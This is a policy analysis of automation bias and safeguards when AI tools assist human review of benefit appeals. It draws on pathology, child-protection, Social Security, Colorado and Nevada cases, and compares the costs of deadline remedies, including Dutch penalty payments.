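Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure on 28 pathology experts, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. For half the images they had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system, highly accurate on about half the images but with substantial errors on the rest.

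The AI improved the experts' estimates overall. But in 38 of the 560 assisted assessments (about 7%), an expert who had been right without the AI switched to its wrong answer. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold that matters for genetic testing. The 7% understates the danger to an appellant who received a wrong decision, because the 560 assessments include all those in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong.

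These switches were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 each. But when experts did switch, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 without it. With so few cases, that difference could easily be partly due to chance. The evidence on anchoring is firmer because it draws on all the assessments. Without the countdown, experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.41 in their final answers and their own earlier estimate a weight of 0.57. With it, the weights were almost equal, at 0.48 and 0.50.

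Rosbach and colleagues cite conflicting findings on time pressure. In one study, people relied more on automation when they were short of time, and in another they relied on it less. Rosbach and colleagues also found that experts with more years in the job relied on the AI somewhat less, but Zerilli and colleagues say that automation bias affects experts as much as novices, so an office would be unwise to treat seniority as a safeguard.

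The time pressure in these experiments also differs from that of a legal deadline. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), for example, US military cadets and members of the public have seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belongs to their own side. A benefits reviewer has days, but she knows that 15 other people are waiting. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their study, since pathologists usually feel rushed by the number of cases rather than by a clock on the screen. A reviewer with 40 minutes per file will probably rely on the model more than one with two hours, but the countdown experiments do not show how much more.

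Experiments may also exaggerate automation bias when participants have no reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Several of the nine gave tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend to paid online workers, who benefit most from finishing quickly. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did realistic tasks.

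### Officials who overrode the model

The best-known evidence of officials resisting a faulty model comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20 using past records. If a child's predicted risk of foster care or another placement was high enough, the screen flagged the report, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

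The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some scores, mainly because database queries wrongly returned zeros. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen in 10,946 reports. The displayed score was too low in 53% of reports and too high in 24%, though usually by a small amount.

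Workers paid attention to the tool but did not always follow it. After its launch, they investigated 77% of the reports that warranted a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the others, down from 61%. In 1,958 reports, the fault hid a flag that should have appeared, yet workers investigated these about as often as reports with a correct flag. When the score was too low, the families they investigated were more likely to need services than families with a similar but correctly calculated score, so the workers seem to have had good reasons to investigate.

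The fault did not affect families at random, and those affected were probably at higher risk in ways that workers could see. This weakens any claim about how well the workers spotted errors, but it suggests that they used other information. They had the phone call itself and could still open the original records, which were correct. Many had also learned the job before the tool arrived. Fogliato and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, which also matters to any benefits office whose experienced staff are retiring.

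The Allegheny study's evidence is weakest on the error that matters most in benefit appeals, a falsely alarming score. A person accused of fraud needs a reviewer to reject such a score, but the study's strong evidence concerns falsely reassuring ones. Only 41 reports carried a flag by mistake. Workers investigated these more often than similar reports without a flag, and the families turned out to need services less often. This may reflect automation bias, but 41 cases are too few to be sure. Fogliato and colleagues also describe earlier research on judges in Maryland, who tended to discount sentencing recommendations when a calculation error had made them too high. Officials may therefore be able to resist a harsh recommendation, at least when they hear both sides in court.

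A later trial gives stronger evidence that officials can use a score well. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. When deciding whether to investigate, teams of about five social workers could see a risk score for about half of the families, chosen at random. They recorded the score in at least 73% of those cases.

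Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined measure of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small effect that was barely statistically significant. The teams did not carry out more investigations overall, and they did not simply pick the children with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone.

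The Colorado model drew mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation, so the team had information the score left out. The team also heard the allegation read aloud before anyone looked up the score. A reviewer who has only the model's data has neither advantage. The trial measured whether access to a generally useful score helped, so it does not show how often the teams would have caught a wrong score.

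### Safeguards and what they cost in days

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban conclude that existing research does not settle which forms of oversight work in benefits offices. The OECD's *Future directions for BPA*, which covers behavioural science in public administration, also calls for research into how civil servants can use AI safely. Public bodies must therefore choose safeguards based largely on indirect evidence, though they can at least estimate the cost.

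In the invented office, seven reviewers have a total of 210 hours in five days, and examining 100 appeals takes 200 of those hours. That leaves six minutes per appeal for everything else. The times for extra work in this table are assumed, and an office should replace them with its own.

| Safeguard | Evidence that it reduces reliance | Assumed extra work | Added business days for seven reviewers |
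|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the output until the reviewer records a view | Mixed | 10 minutes per appeal | 0.4 |
| A different reviewer | Indirect | 15 minutes per appeal to learn the file | 0.6, or more if nobody is free |
| Minimum time per appeal | Indirect | None if reviews already take two hours | 0 |
| Written reasons | Some, from research on accountability | 20 minutes per appeal | 0.8 |
| Seeded test cases | They measure reliance and may also discourage it | Five extra cases | 0.2 |
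| Caseload limit | Indirect | None for 100 appeals | 0, or more if appeals rise |

Without any safeguards, the seven reviewers finish in about 4.8 days, so they have time for the test cases but not the written reasons. With all six safeguards, they need almost seven days. The office would have to employ ten reviewers to finish within five days.

Hiding the model's output until people have made their own decision may not fully prevent anchoring, because they can still change their minds when they see it. Fogliato and colleagues report mixed results from studies that asked people for a decision before showing them a recommendation. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people answered questions and then discussed them with a chatbot, and their accuracy rose from about 56% to 69%. When the chatbot's guess was wrong, they still moved towards it, though only about half as far as when it was right. On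 the experiment's scale, a person who had given the wrong answer a 20% chance would typically have raised that to about 36%.

Even when the score is hidden, the reviewer still knows that the office stopped the payment. Hiding the score works best if she has to record her view and the evidence for it before seeing the score, and then explain any later change. But staff may resent the extra step, and a reviewer who does can get through it in a few seconds by typing "agree with decision". Zerilli and colleagues warn that people tend to like a system less the more it forces them to pay attention.

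A different reviewer is not defending her own decision, which is a good reason for rules like Colorado's. But she can still make the first caseworker's mistake if she reads the same screen. She should have information the model did not, for example from the original documents or a phone call with the claimant. The officials in both child-protection studies had such information.

The office should also avoid making reversals harder than refusals. In Allegheny, workers needed a supervisor's approval only when they wanted to go against the flag, and this was the one place where the study found a hint of automation bias. If a benefits reviewer needs a manager's signature to restore a payment but not to refuse an appeal, she has a reason to refuse on the fifth day. Checking a random sample of both reversals and refusals would be fairer.

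A minimum time per appeal prevents ten-minute reviews but doesn't ensure that reviewers read the files. The Los Angeles caseworkers spent as long on questions with suggestions as on questions without them, and still followed wrong suggestions. If the three reviewers in the earlier example had to spend at least an hour on each of the 60 files they had been approving unexamined, they would finish after 7.8 days instead of five. They would still correct only 32 decisions if they left those files open on the screen while doing other work.

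The evidence for requiring written reasons is stronger. Zerilli and colleagues find that making officials accountable for their decisions seems to counteract some automation bias, and Fogliato and colleagues cite similar research. The reasons have to refer to evidence other than the score, or a reviewer could comply by copying the model's explanation. In the payroll case, a reviewer who had to list on a form the documents showing that the woman had worked after April would have found it hard to miss that the wages belonged to someone else. Letting an AI system draft the reasons would remove much of this benefit.

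Warning caseworkers about the model's error rate takes almost no time, but the evidence that it helps is disputed. Zerilli and colleagues cite simulated trials in which warnings made judges rely less on inaccurate risk scores. Gosciak and colleagues consider the evidence limited and note that warnings can also make people distrust correct suggestions. For appeals, the most useful warning would give the share of recently appealed suggestions that turned out to be wrong, which may be far higher than the model's general error rate.

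Seeded test cases are invented or old files with a known error, which managers mix in with the real appeals. Because the office already knows the right answers, it can use these files to measure how often reviewers miss errors, which the reversal rate doesn't show. If reviewers miss the error in 14 of 20 test files, the office has roughly the problem in the invented example, even if it meets every deadline. In the Los Angeles experiment, researchers similarly planted wrong suggestions and counted how many people followed them. Two experts had to confirm the answer to each question in that experiment, so building a good set of test files will take skilled staff away from appeals for a while. The office can do that work before the five-day limit takes effect.

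A caseload limit addresses the pressure to skip files. If each reviewer may decide no more than three appeals a day, seven reviewers can decide 105 within a five-day deadline. If 130 arrive at once, 25 people get a late answer. Without the limit, the office could answer all 130 on time by leaving some files unexamined. The 25 people with late answers would at least know about the delay and could complain. Someone whose appeal got only ten minutes of review would receive a letter on time and couldn't tell from it that the review had been so short.

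## Using AI to decide appeals faster

An office that cannot hire more reviewers may try to help its current ones work faster. In the hypothetical office with 14 reviewers, each appeal takes two hours. If an AI tool cut that by 15 minutes, the office could decide 48 appeals a day instead of 42, the same gain as hiring two more reviewers.

The 15 minutes must be the time left after the reviewer has checked the tool's output. The risk also depends on which part of the review the tool takes over. The table uses the payroll case, in which an office stopped a woman's benefit because of another worker's wages.

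| Task | What a tool might produce in the payroll case | What a mistake could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting appeals | A place near the front of the queue, because her payments have stopped | Make someone wait longer |
| Summarising the file | A page listing the fraud score, the payroll entry and the dismissal letter | Leave out a document that the reviewer then never opens |
| Drafting questions | A question to the employer about the dates of the wages | Waste a day, or leave a gap in the evidence |
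| Drafting the decision | A letter that upholds or cancels the decision, with reasons | Lead the reviewer to the wrong outcome |
| Checking a finished decision | An alert that the decision does not mention the dismissal letter | Miss an error, or waste time on a false alarm |

If a tool sorts appeals badly, someone waits too long, but the reviewer still reads the file without seeing a suggested answer. If a tool drafts a decision badly, the claimant can lose her benefit. Good results on one task are therefore weak evidence of how well a tool will do on another.

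### Sorting and checking in Social Security appeals

Most people who appealed a refusal of US disability benefits between 2008 and 2019 waited more than a year, and nearly 110,000 applicants died before they had a final decision. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Social Security Administration (SSA), which runs the programme, introduced AI into these appeals. Kurt Glaze devised one of the tools, and a co-author was a senior manager in the office responsible for much of the work, so both know the subject well but are not neutral.

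In one project, data scientists trained algorithms to sort waiting cases into small batches with similar features. Staff who had just looked up the rules on back injuries, for example, might decide a second back case faster. The project changed only the order of the work, and the same employees handled the cases, so the average wait could fall only if they spent less time on each case. Glaze and colleagues say the batches "appeared to reduce processing time" and the need to redo faulty cases, but they give no figures, and the project ran for only a limited time.

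Another model estimated each person's chance of an award from basic data about the case. The office moved likely awards up the queue but did not show the estimates to the people deciding the cases. The model marked about 10% of cases as likely awards, although only 2.5% to 3% of cases normally ended in a fully favourable decision, so at most three in ten of the marked cases were full awards. That accuracy is tolerable for sorting cases, though it would be very poor for drafting decisions. If the model marked a case wrongly, the person got an earlier answer, and the estimate could not influence the decision.

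The SSA also uses a model to identify disability claims that will probably succeed, so that it can award benefits without a costly hearing. A mistaken award costs public money but does not leave a disabled person without an income. An office with a five-day limit could similarly restore payments at once where the evidence clearly favours the claimant and keep its reviewers for the other appeals.

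The SSA's most ambitious tool, Insight, checks written decisions for about 30 kinds of possible error. It extracts the findings from the text, compares them with the agency's records and displays alerts, but does not recommend an outcome. If a decision relies on a rule for a particular age group, for example, the software can check the claimant's date of birth. Such checks suit the mistakes that the SSA found in its own appeals, nearly all of which were inadvertent. Staff had probably developed shortcuts that usually, but not always, led to the right result.

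In early 2017 the SSA let some appeals staff volunteer to try Insight. The tool did not slow them down, and a large majority of those who answered a survey found its alerts accurate and easy to interpret. Later internal studies linked its use to better decisions and more efficient processing. Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy have been limited. The volunteers may also have liked the tool more than their colleagues would have.

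Insight contributed little to the SSA's clearest measured gain. The office that handles the last level of appeal closed 94 cases per staff member in the 2009 fiscal year and 161 in 2017, an increase of 71%. The office had set productivity targets, reorganised the flow of cases and cut the time trainees needed to become fully productive from 18 months to five. Insight reached all the appeals staff only in late 2017, and it eventually cost millions of dollars. An agency preparing for a short deadline should probably try better training and case handling first, while checking that the extra decisions are correct.

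### Drafting questions in the Colorado trial

A randomised trial in Colorado measured more carefully how much time AI saves, although it covered first decisions on unemployment claims, not appeals. Magesh and colleagues built a tool for fact-finding, the stage when caseworkers send questions to the claimant or former employer to establish what happened. One model suggested topics to ask about, such as an accusation of falling asleep on a night shift. The caseworker chose from these topics or typed her own instructions, and another model drafted questions that she could edit, delete or add to.

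Eight of the state's adjudicators, the caseworkers who decide these claims, worked through 200 old claims from people who had quit their jobs. Four adjudicators handled each claim, two with the tool and two without. Each adjudicator alternated weekly between using the tool and working without it, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. One adjudicator was promoted partway through and left some claims unfinished, so the trial produced 788 drafts instead of 800. Six members of the state's quality assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

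Adjudicators with the tool finished four seconds sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.8). Some easy claims seem to have gone faster. On complicated claims, adjudicators used the time they saved to edit the draft so that it focused on the important details.

The quality raters had no clear preference between the drafts that adjudicators wrote with the tool and those they wrote alone (p=0.37). Questionnaires averaged 4.3 questions with the tool and 3.8 without it. An extra question may uncover a useful fact, but under a five-day limit it also gives the claimant more to answer before anyone can decide her case.

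All eight adjudicators still called the tool somewhat or very useful, so an agency that relied on a staff survey would probably have bought it. Only half thought it saved time, however, and all eight said they needed to edit its drafts.

The tool's unedited drafts did fairly well against the questionnaires the state had originally sent. Quality raters preferred the tool's version in 54% of comparisons and the original in 31%, though with only 90 comparisons, chance could explain the difference (p=0.1). But the raters also preferred the questionnaires that the trial's adjudicators wrote without the tool over the originals, by 56% to 26%.

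Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations for why a tool that compared well with past work did not help the people in the trial. The eight adjudicators may have been more skilled than average, since the state did not select them at random. They also worked in unusually good conditions, with no backlog and the relevant facts together on one screen. Knowing they were in a trial may also have made them more careful (a Hawthorne effect). The trial cannot separate these explanations. If the good conditions were the main reason, an appeals office could get much of the same improvement by giving reviewers enough time and a well-organised file.

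Magesh and colleagues expect the tool to help more during a surge, when offices hire inexperienced staff. Two adjudicators said the tool often gave them new topics to pursue. Their unaided drafts were worse than their colleagues', and the gap disappeared when they used the tool. This gives the prediction some support, but two people are a very small sample, and nobody in the trial was working under the pressure of a backlog.

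The trial also used old technology. The agencies required claimants' data to stay on the state's own system, so the researchers used small versions of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. Much stronger models are now available, and their drafts might need less editing. A caseworker would still have to read the claim to know whether the questions were the right ones.

### Drafting decisions in Nevada

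Nevada used AI for a riskier task, drafting the appeal decision itself. The state's weekly unemployment claims rose from about 20,000 to 200,000 during the pandemic, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*, and appeals piled up. More than 40,000 appeals were waiting when Christopher Sewell took over the state's employment department in 2023. That September, the department began working with Google on a tool to decide them faster.

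The department cleared more than 35,000 appeals from its backlog before the tool was ready. By mid-2024 it had just over 10,000 appeals outstanding, about 1,500 of them from the pandemic, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. State officials approved a $1 million contract with Google in August. The next month, in Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, Sewell put the backlog below 5,000, and the launch was still months away.

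In Nevada, a reviewer called a referee hears the evidence by video. Software transcribes the hearing, and the AI system receives the transcript and the documents. It searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals, then drafts a decision to approve, deny or modify the benefit. This method, retrieval-augmented generation, gives a general language model the relevant texts, so the state did not have to train a new one.

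Referees have an easier time agreeing with the draft than disagreeing. A referee who agrees just signs it, while one who disagrees has to revise it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. The department needs these investigations to find faults in the tool, but a busy referee may also worry that they will lead to questions about her own work.

The contract required the tool to decide correctly 90% of the time, as judged by state workers. The department tested it on old appeals and delayed the launch because of the results. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the tool sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the documents in an appeal. Sewell said the department had fixed both problems, but he admitted that teaching the tool to make accurate rulings was taking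 "a lot longer than we thought".

The missing documents are the more serious fault, because a referee can look up a legal citation in the draft but can't tell from the draft that a letter has been left out. In the payroll case, the missing document could have been the one confirming the woman's dismissal.

Accounts conflict on when the tool came into use. In May 2025 the department's IT chief, Carl Stanfield, told Route Fifty that it was already working and had made appeals four times faster. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for an award from the national association of state IT chiefs, claimed a cut in turnaround time of up to 75%, which is equivalent to being up to four times faster. But according to a story AP (2026) circulated on 10 March, the department was still preparing to introduce the tool.

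The 2025 claims may describe tests or a limited trial. The award entry gives no data to support them. It also attributes the timeliness benchmarks to the Department of Justice, although the federal standards for unemployment appeals come from the Department of Labor. By March 2026 the project's total price was $2.6 million, and the state had spent about $1.1 million of it.

The department has since begun using the tool, according to Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026). The state has not reviewed how often the system fails or automation bias affects the result. Legislators said they had heard of people who lost their benefits and could not speak to a human during the appeal. The drafting tool may not be the cause, since the plan was for a referee to keep holding every hearing, but nobody can tell without a review.

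On 27 August 2026, a legislative committee approved a request for a bill to set basic standards for AI in state and local government. The legislature will consider it in the session that begins on 1 February 2027. Senator Dina Neal, who proposed it, wants an audit if agencies reply that everything is fine. A Republican Assembly member worried that the bill might conflict with President Trump's executive order against state regulation of AI.

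### How much time a drafted decision saves

Officials have compared the five minutes the tool takes to draft a decision with the several hours a decision can take without it. Checking the draft could add another 10 to 30 minutes, a department spokesperson told The Nevada Independent. A decision therefore takes 15 to 35 minutes with the tool, compared with 10 minutes to several hours for a referee working alone.

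| Time a referee needs alone | Time saved if checking takes 10 minutes | Time saved if checking takes 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes lost | 25 minutes lost |
| 15 minutes | None | 20 minutes lost |
| 1 hour | 45 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 3 hours, the average that officials gave in 2024 | 2 hours 45 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |

Easy cases presumably need the least checking, so a loss of 25 minutes is unlikely. But Stanfield estimated that a very simple decision takes 15 minutes to write by hand, and the tool saves no time on those. Simple factual disputes, such as a mismatched payroll number, are also the appeals where a five-day limit makes the most sense.

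AI saves a lot of time on long cases if half an hour is enough to check the draft. A hearing can last up to five hours, and the referee has to compare the draft with what the witnesses said. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, whose lawyers represent claimants, told Gizmodo that the savings appear only "if the review is very cursory". That seems too strong for decisions that used to take a full day to write, because the referee attended the hearing. It is closer to the truth for decisions that took an hour to write, since a careful check could use up much of the time saved.

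The department's estimate of the checking time has also changed. Stanfield put it at three to five minutes in 2025, and a year later the spokesperson put it at 10 to 30 minutes. The longer estimate is more reassuring for claimants, but it means the tool saves less time.

Faster drafting does not shorten the wait for a hearing, because the referee uses the tool only after the hearing. If a claimant waits four weeks for her hearing and the referee writes the decision the same day, cutting the writing time from three hours to 35 minutes brings her answer forward by only a few hours. The saving could be much greater in an office where cases wait weeks after the hearing before anyone writes the decision. Nevada's process allows the referee up to 30 days to write it.

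Referees could also use the time they save to hold more hearings. If a referee has six usable hours a day and each hearing takes one hour, she completes 1.5 appeals a day when each decision takes three hours to write. If each decision takes 35 minutes, she completes about 3.8, so the queue for hearings would shrink much faster. If decisions take only 15 minutes to write without the tool, she completes 4.8 a day whether or not she uses it.

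### What 90% accuracy means for appellants

A tool that only just meets Nevada's requirement would produce 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000 appeals. If referees catch 80 of them, 20 people receive a wrong decision. If they catch 40, the number is 60.

An overall accuracy figure can also hide whom the mistakes affect. Suppose 25 of every 100 appellants are entitled to the benefit. A tool that decided the other 75 appeals correctly, but only 15 of these 25, would be 90% accurate. It would still wrongly refuse 40% of the people entitled to the benefit. A contract should set a separate accuracy requirement for appeals that ought to succeed.

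Nevada's measure counts state workers' judgement as correct, so it cannot show whether the tool makes fewer mistakes than they do. Amy Perez, who oversaw the modernisation of unemployment systems in Colorado and at the US Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that agencies should introduce such tools only if they are at least as good as a human. The department could test this by asking independent experts to decide a sample of old appeals, then comparing their answers with the tool's drafts and the referees' original decisions.

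Gizmodo also cited a test in which commercial legal research tools using the same retrieval method gave wrong or misleading answers between 17% and 33% of the time. Those results are at least two years old and models have improved greatly since, so they are weak evidence of the error rate in Nevada today. But as errors become rarer, they can be harder for a referee to catch. If one draft in 50 is wrong, a referee may sign correct drafts for weeks and be less alert when the faulty one arrives.

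### Whether to keep AI out of the review

Colorado's rules on automated decisions ban AI assistance in human review, while Nevada's referees start their decisions from an AI draft. The best evidence for a ban is the experiment with Los Angeles caseworkers, whose accuracy fell by about half when they saw a chatbot's wrong suggestion. A reviewer may be the last person able to catch such a mistake. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a Nevada court cannot replace a referee's findings of fact with its own. If a referee signs a draft that contains an invented fact, the court may have to accept that fact.

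Pressure at work may make referees less willing to correct an AI draft. In *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll argues that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts will look like the bottleneck in a system the director has championed. Driscoll compares Nevada with US health insurers accused in lawsuits of letting doctors spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a Nevada referee has heard the claimant's evidence in person before the draft appears. But the hearing protects the claimant less if the referee has held 20 more hearings since and relies mainly on the AI's account to remember it.

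The department in Nevada also does not need claimants' consent to use the tool. Letting claimants refuse would be simple because referees can still write decisions themselves. The office would have to apply the same deadline whether or not a claimant refused, or people would accept the tool just to get their money sooner.

The argument for allowing AI starts with the harm that slow, inconsistent human review already does. The deaths among disability applicants are the gravest example, and Glaze and colleagues note that judges in the same programme still differ widely. The Los Angeles experiment also supports allowing AI, because even the worst chatbots made caseworkers more accurate on average, although a model's suggestions may be wrong more often in appeals.

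A complete ban would also rule out tools like Insight that look for errors in the reviewer's work. If a reviewer applies the rule for the wrong age group, software that flags the error by checking the claimant's date of birth helps the claimant without undermining the reviewer's independence. A ban only on AI that recommends or drafts an outcome would address most of the danger and still allow these tools. It should also cover AI summaries, unless the reviewer reads the original documents too, because a summary can influence her decision by leaving something out.

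If an agency wants AI drafts despite the risk, it should at least have the reviewer record her own view first. In Nevada, a referee could do this in a few minutes at the end of each hearing, before the system produces a draft. Independent experts could then compare the referee's notes, the draft and the signed decision in a sample of cases, and count how often the tool led a referee to correct a mistake and how often it led one to abandon the right answer. This would provide much of the review that Nevada's legislators are asking for.

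## How often deadlines are missed, and what follows

Nevada turned to AI when more than 40,000 unemployment appeals were waiting. Many other states still take far longer than federal targets allow. In the year to March 2026, open first-level appeals across the country were 149.2 days old on average, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *National Training Conference for Unemployment Insurance Appellate Professionals* (2026), a notice to state agencies. State averages ranged from 7.7 to 630.5 days, and 19 states exceeded the federal limit of 30 days.

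None of those claimants could use the 30-day figure to demand a decision. It is a target for a state's whole caseload, like the older standard of 60% of first-level decisions within 30 days and 80% within 45, whereas SNAP's 60-day deadline applies to each household. Only federal officials can act on a missed target, and they review the state's overall results rather than individual claims.

### Results for unemployment appeals

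In the 2023 fiscal year, states decided 23.3% of first-level unemployment insurance appeals within 30 days, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Building Resilience* (2025). Appeals were recovering from the pandemic more slowly than other parts of the unemployment insurance system. The department's 2025 guidance, *Improve Program Performance and Operate the UI Program Effectively*, found many states still struggling with appeals and cited old technology, training needs and shrinking staff.

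A state can meet the standard's 45-day requirement while missing its 30-day requirement. The Washington Employment Security Department's *ETA 9054 Lower Authority Appeals* (2026) covers 2,392 decisions from April 2026. About 27% came within 30 days, less than half the required share, but 84% came within 45 days, which was enough. Eight people had waited more than 120 days. One month of data can't show whether Washington complies, because the federal government measures a full year.

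Michigan, whose fraud system once wrongly accused tens of thousands of people, now decides most first-level appeals in about 24 days. Moody on the Market's *Michigan unemployment system shows mixed results in 2025 report* adds that about 21% of the state's benefit payments were incorrect, more than double the federal limit. A state can therefore decide appeals quickly and still make many payment errors, though these errors arise before any appeal and are not evidence of bad reviews.

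People who lose at the first level may face another long wait. The federal targets for second-level appeals are 50% within 45 days and 80% within 75, according to Schloesser's *USDOL Key Performance Indicators from a Federal Perspective*. In the year to March 2026, open appeals at that level were 172.9 days old on average, and six states had not submitted the required reports.

Offices that hear SNAP and Medicaid cases have deadlines that apply to each person's case. The West Virginia Office of Inspector General's *July 2025 Report* (2025) records a 100% on-time rate for the state hearings board's written decisions that month, when the board decided 233 cases. That is only about ten cases per working day, and one state's report on its own performance is weak evidence that individual deadlines make offices faster. But it suggests that a hearings office can meet a standard that also covers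 the slowest fifth of cases.

### What the federal government does about slow states

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard for Appeals Promptness* (1972) requires states to submit a plan each December for meeting the 60% and 80% targets in the following year. A state that misses either target, or whose open appeals are too old, also has to write a corrective action plan, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Measures/Programs to be Addressed in the Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 State Quality*.

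If the state still does not improve, the U.S. Department of Labor increases the pressure. Its *FY 2027 National Priorities for the UI Program* describes "Strike Teams" that it sent to poorly performing states in fiscal year 2026. For 2027, the department promises intensive monitoring and audits, and threatens to withhold the grants that pay for running the programme.

Withholding the grant is an awkward penalty for delay, because it pays the reviewers. An office that is late partly because it is short of staff would lose more staff, and claimants would wait longer. Funding is already tight. In *State Unemployment Insurance and Employment Service Operations*, its 2027 budget request, the U.S. Department of Labor asks for about $2.76 billion for state administration, the same amount Congress has provided every year since 2023.

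In its plan for reforming the system, the U.S. Department of Labor called its enforcement authority "not well structured" for the task and asked Congress for more practical tools. The 2027 budget request again sought "meaningful enforcement authority", along with the ability to reward states that do well.

A target can therefore go unmet for years. The North Carolina Office of the State Auditor found that the state had not met the federal standard for first payments since 2011. That standard works the same way as the appeals standard. More than 13,500 of the state's first payments took over 35 days.

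Appeals also compete with other federal priorities. The budget request's performance table for unemployment insurance has measures of first payments, overpayments and improper payments, but none of appeals. In June 2026 the Department told states to act at once against fraud, waste and abuse, and threatened penalties if they did not (Mulvihill, *US tells states to deal with unemployment fraud*, Associated Press). A state agency that could be penalized for paying the wrong person, but only has to fill in a plan if it is late to correct a wrongful refusal, will probably put its experienced staff on fraud.

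Claimants cannot easily check what their state has promised to do. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Additional Planning Guidance for the Fiscal Year 2027 Unemployment Insurance State Quality* (2026) bars states from publishing the larger document that includes their corrective plans, because it contains sensitive information about fraud controls. That is a good reason to withhold the fraud section, but a poor one to withhold a plan for hiring hearing officers.

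### What can follow a late decision

For most unemployment claimants, a missed decision deadline has no consequence in their own case. A public body that adopts a five-business-day limit can choose a stronger consequence for missing it, and that choice greatly affects the cost.

As a rough illustration, the hypothetical office with 16 reviewers decides 960 appeals late after its surge of 400 appeals, by an average of 1.7 business days. The table assumes that each appellant has lost $400 a week, that nobody has a stay, and that 30% turn out to be entitled to the benefit. An appellant who wins receives 20 weeks of benefit, worth $8,000.

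| What follows | Who has to act | Cost in the surge | How it can misfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody | None to the office | Staff learn that the limit does not matter |
| A report to a supervisor | The office, then the supervisor | Staff time | The office writes plans while appeals wait |
| Payments restart until the decision | The office, ideally through its payment system | $128,000, about $90,000 of it to ineligible people | Claimants who lose may owe money they have spent |
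| The appellant wins automatically | The office | About $5.4 million to ineligible people | Reviewers refuse doubtful appeals just before time runs out |
| Money for the delay | Usually the claimant, who has to ask | Depends on the daily rate and any grace period | People apply in order to collect, and the money may come out of the budget for reviewers |
| A court order | The claimant, then a judge | Legal fees and court time | The order comes after the decision, or moves one person ahead of others |

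A report to a supervisor is most useful when it comes quickly. IEHP's *2026 Q2 Corrective Action Plans (CAPs) Log* (2026) records that a California health plan met its 72-hour limit for urgent Medicare appeals less than 95% of the time between January and March. The corrective action began on 26 March, before the quarter ended. In the unemployment system, by contrast, an appeal that was late in April 2025 counts towards plans for a fiscal year that began in October 2026.

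Restarting payments is the best remedy for a missed deadline when a subsistence benefit has been stopped. The money goes to the person who is waiting, and the office pays for each day it is late, so managers have a reason to find the oldest files. US disability law provides for this at one late stage. If a judge has awarded benefits and the agency's further review takes more than 110 days, payments begin, and the claimant ordinarily keeps them even if she loses. If she had to repay them, a careful claimant might refuse the money, as she might refuse a stay.

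In the example, the automatic win costs about 60 times as much as restarting payments for ineligible people, because a two-day delay can give someone 20 weeks of benefit. It would be reckless to use it for a driving licence or a permit to handle explosives. It makes more sense when the law puts the burden of proof on the office, as in an accusation of fraud, and the office has produced no evidence by the deadline.

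A cheaper rule sends a late appeal to the next level. In Medicaid managed care, a patient whose private plan misses its appeal deadline can go directly to a state hearing. The patient doesn't win by default, but the slow office no longer controls the case. This helps little if the next office has a longer backlog, and in the US unemployment system the second level is often no faster than the first.

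### Penalty payments in the Netherlands

Dutch law entitles people to payment when a public body takes too long to decide their objection. Under the General Administrative Law Act, the body ordinarily has six weeks, or 12 if it uses an advisory committee, counted from the end of the period for filing an objection. It can extend either period by six weeks. If it is still late, the person sends a written notice of default, and the body then has two more weeks to decide.

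After that, the penalty accrues automatically. At the rates in force in 2025, it is €23 a day for the first 14 days, €35 for the next 14 and €45 for the 14 after that. It stops when the body decides, or after 42 days, so the maximum is €1,442. The body owes nothing if the objection is plainly hopeless or the notice came unreasonably late.

The person can also go to court once the two weeks are over. The judge normally orders the office to decide within another two weeks and sets a further penalty for each day it is late. This matters most to people who have waited longest, because the first penalty stops growing after six weeks and the office then has no financial reason to hurry.

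A five-business-day limit would need a different penalty from the Dutch one, which would in effect extend the limit from one week to three. In the June payroll case, the limit expired on Monday 15 June. If the woman had sent a notice of default the next day, the Dutch penalty would have started only around the end of the month, and the office would have owed nothing for a decision on 26 June. In the hypothetical surge, where no decision is more than about three business days late, the office would owe no penalties.

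Some people filed freedom of information requests mainly to collect the penalty under the scheme, and in 2016 the legislature removed it for those requests. Benefit appeals are less open to this abuse, because an appellant must first have a decision to dispute.

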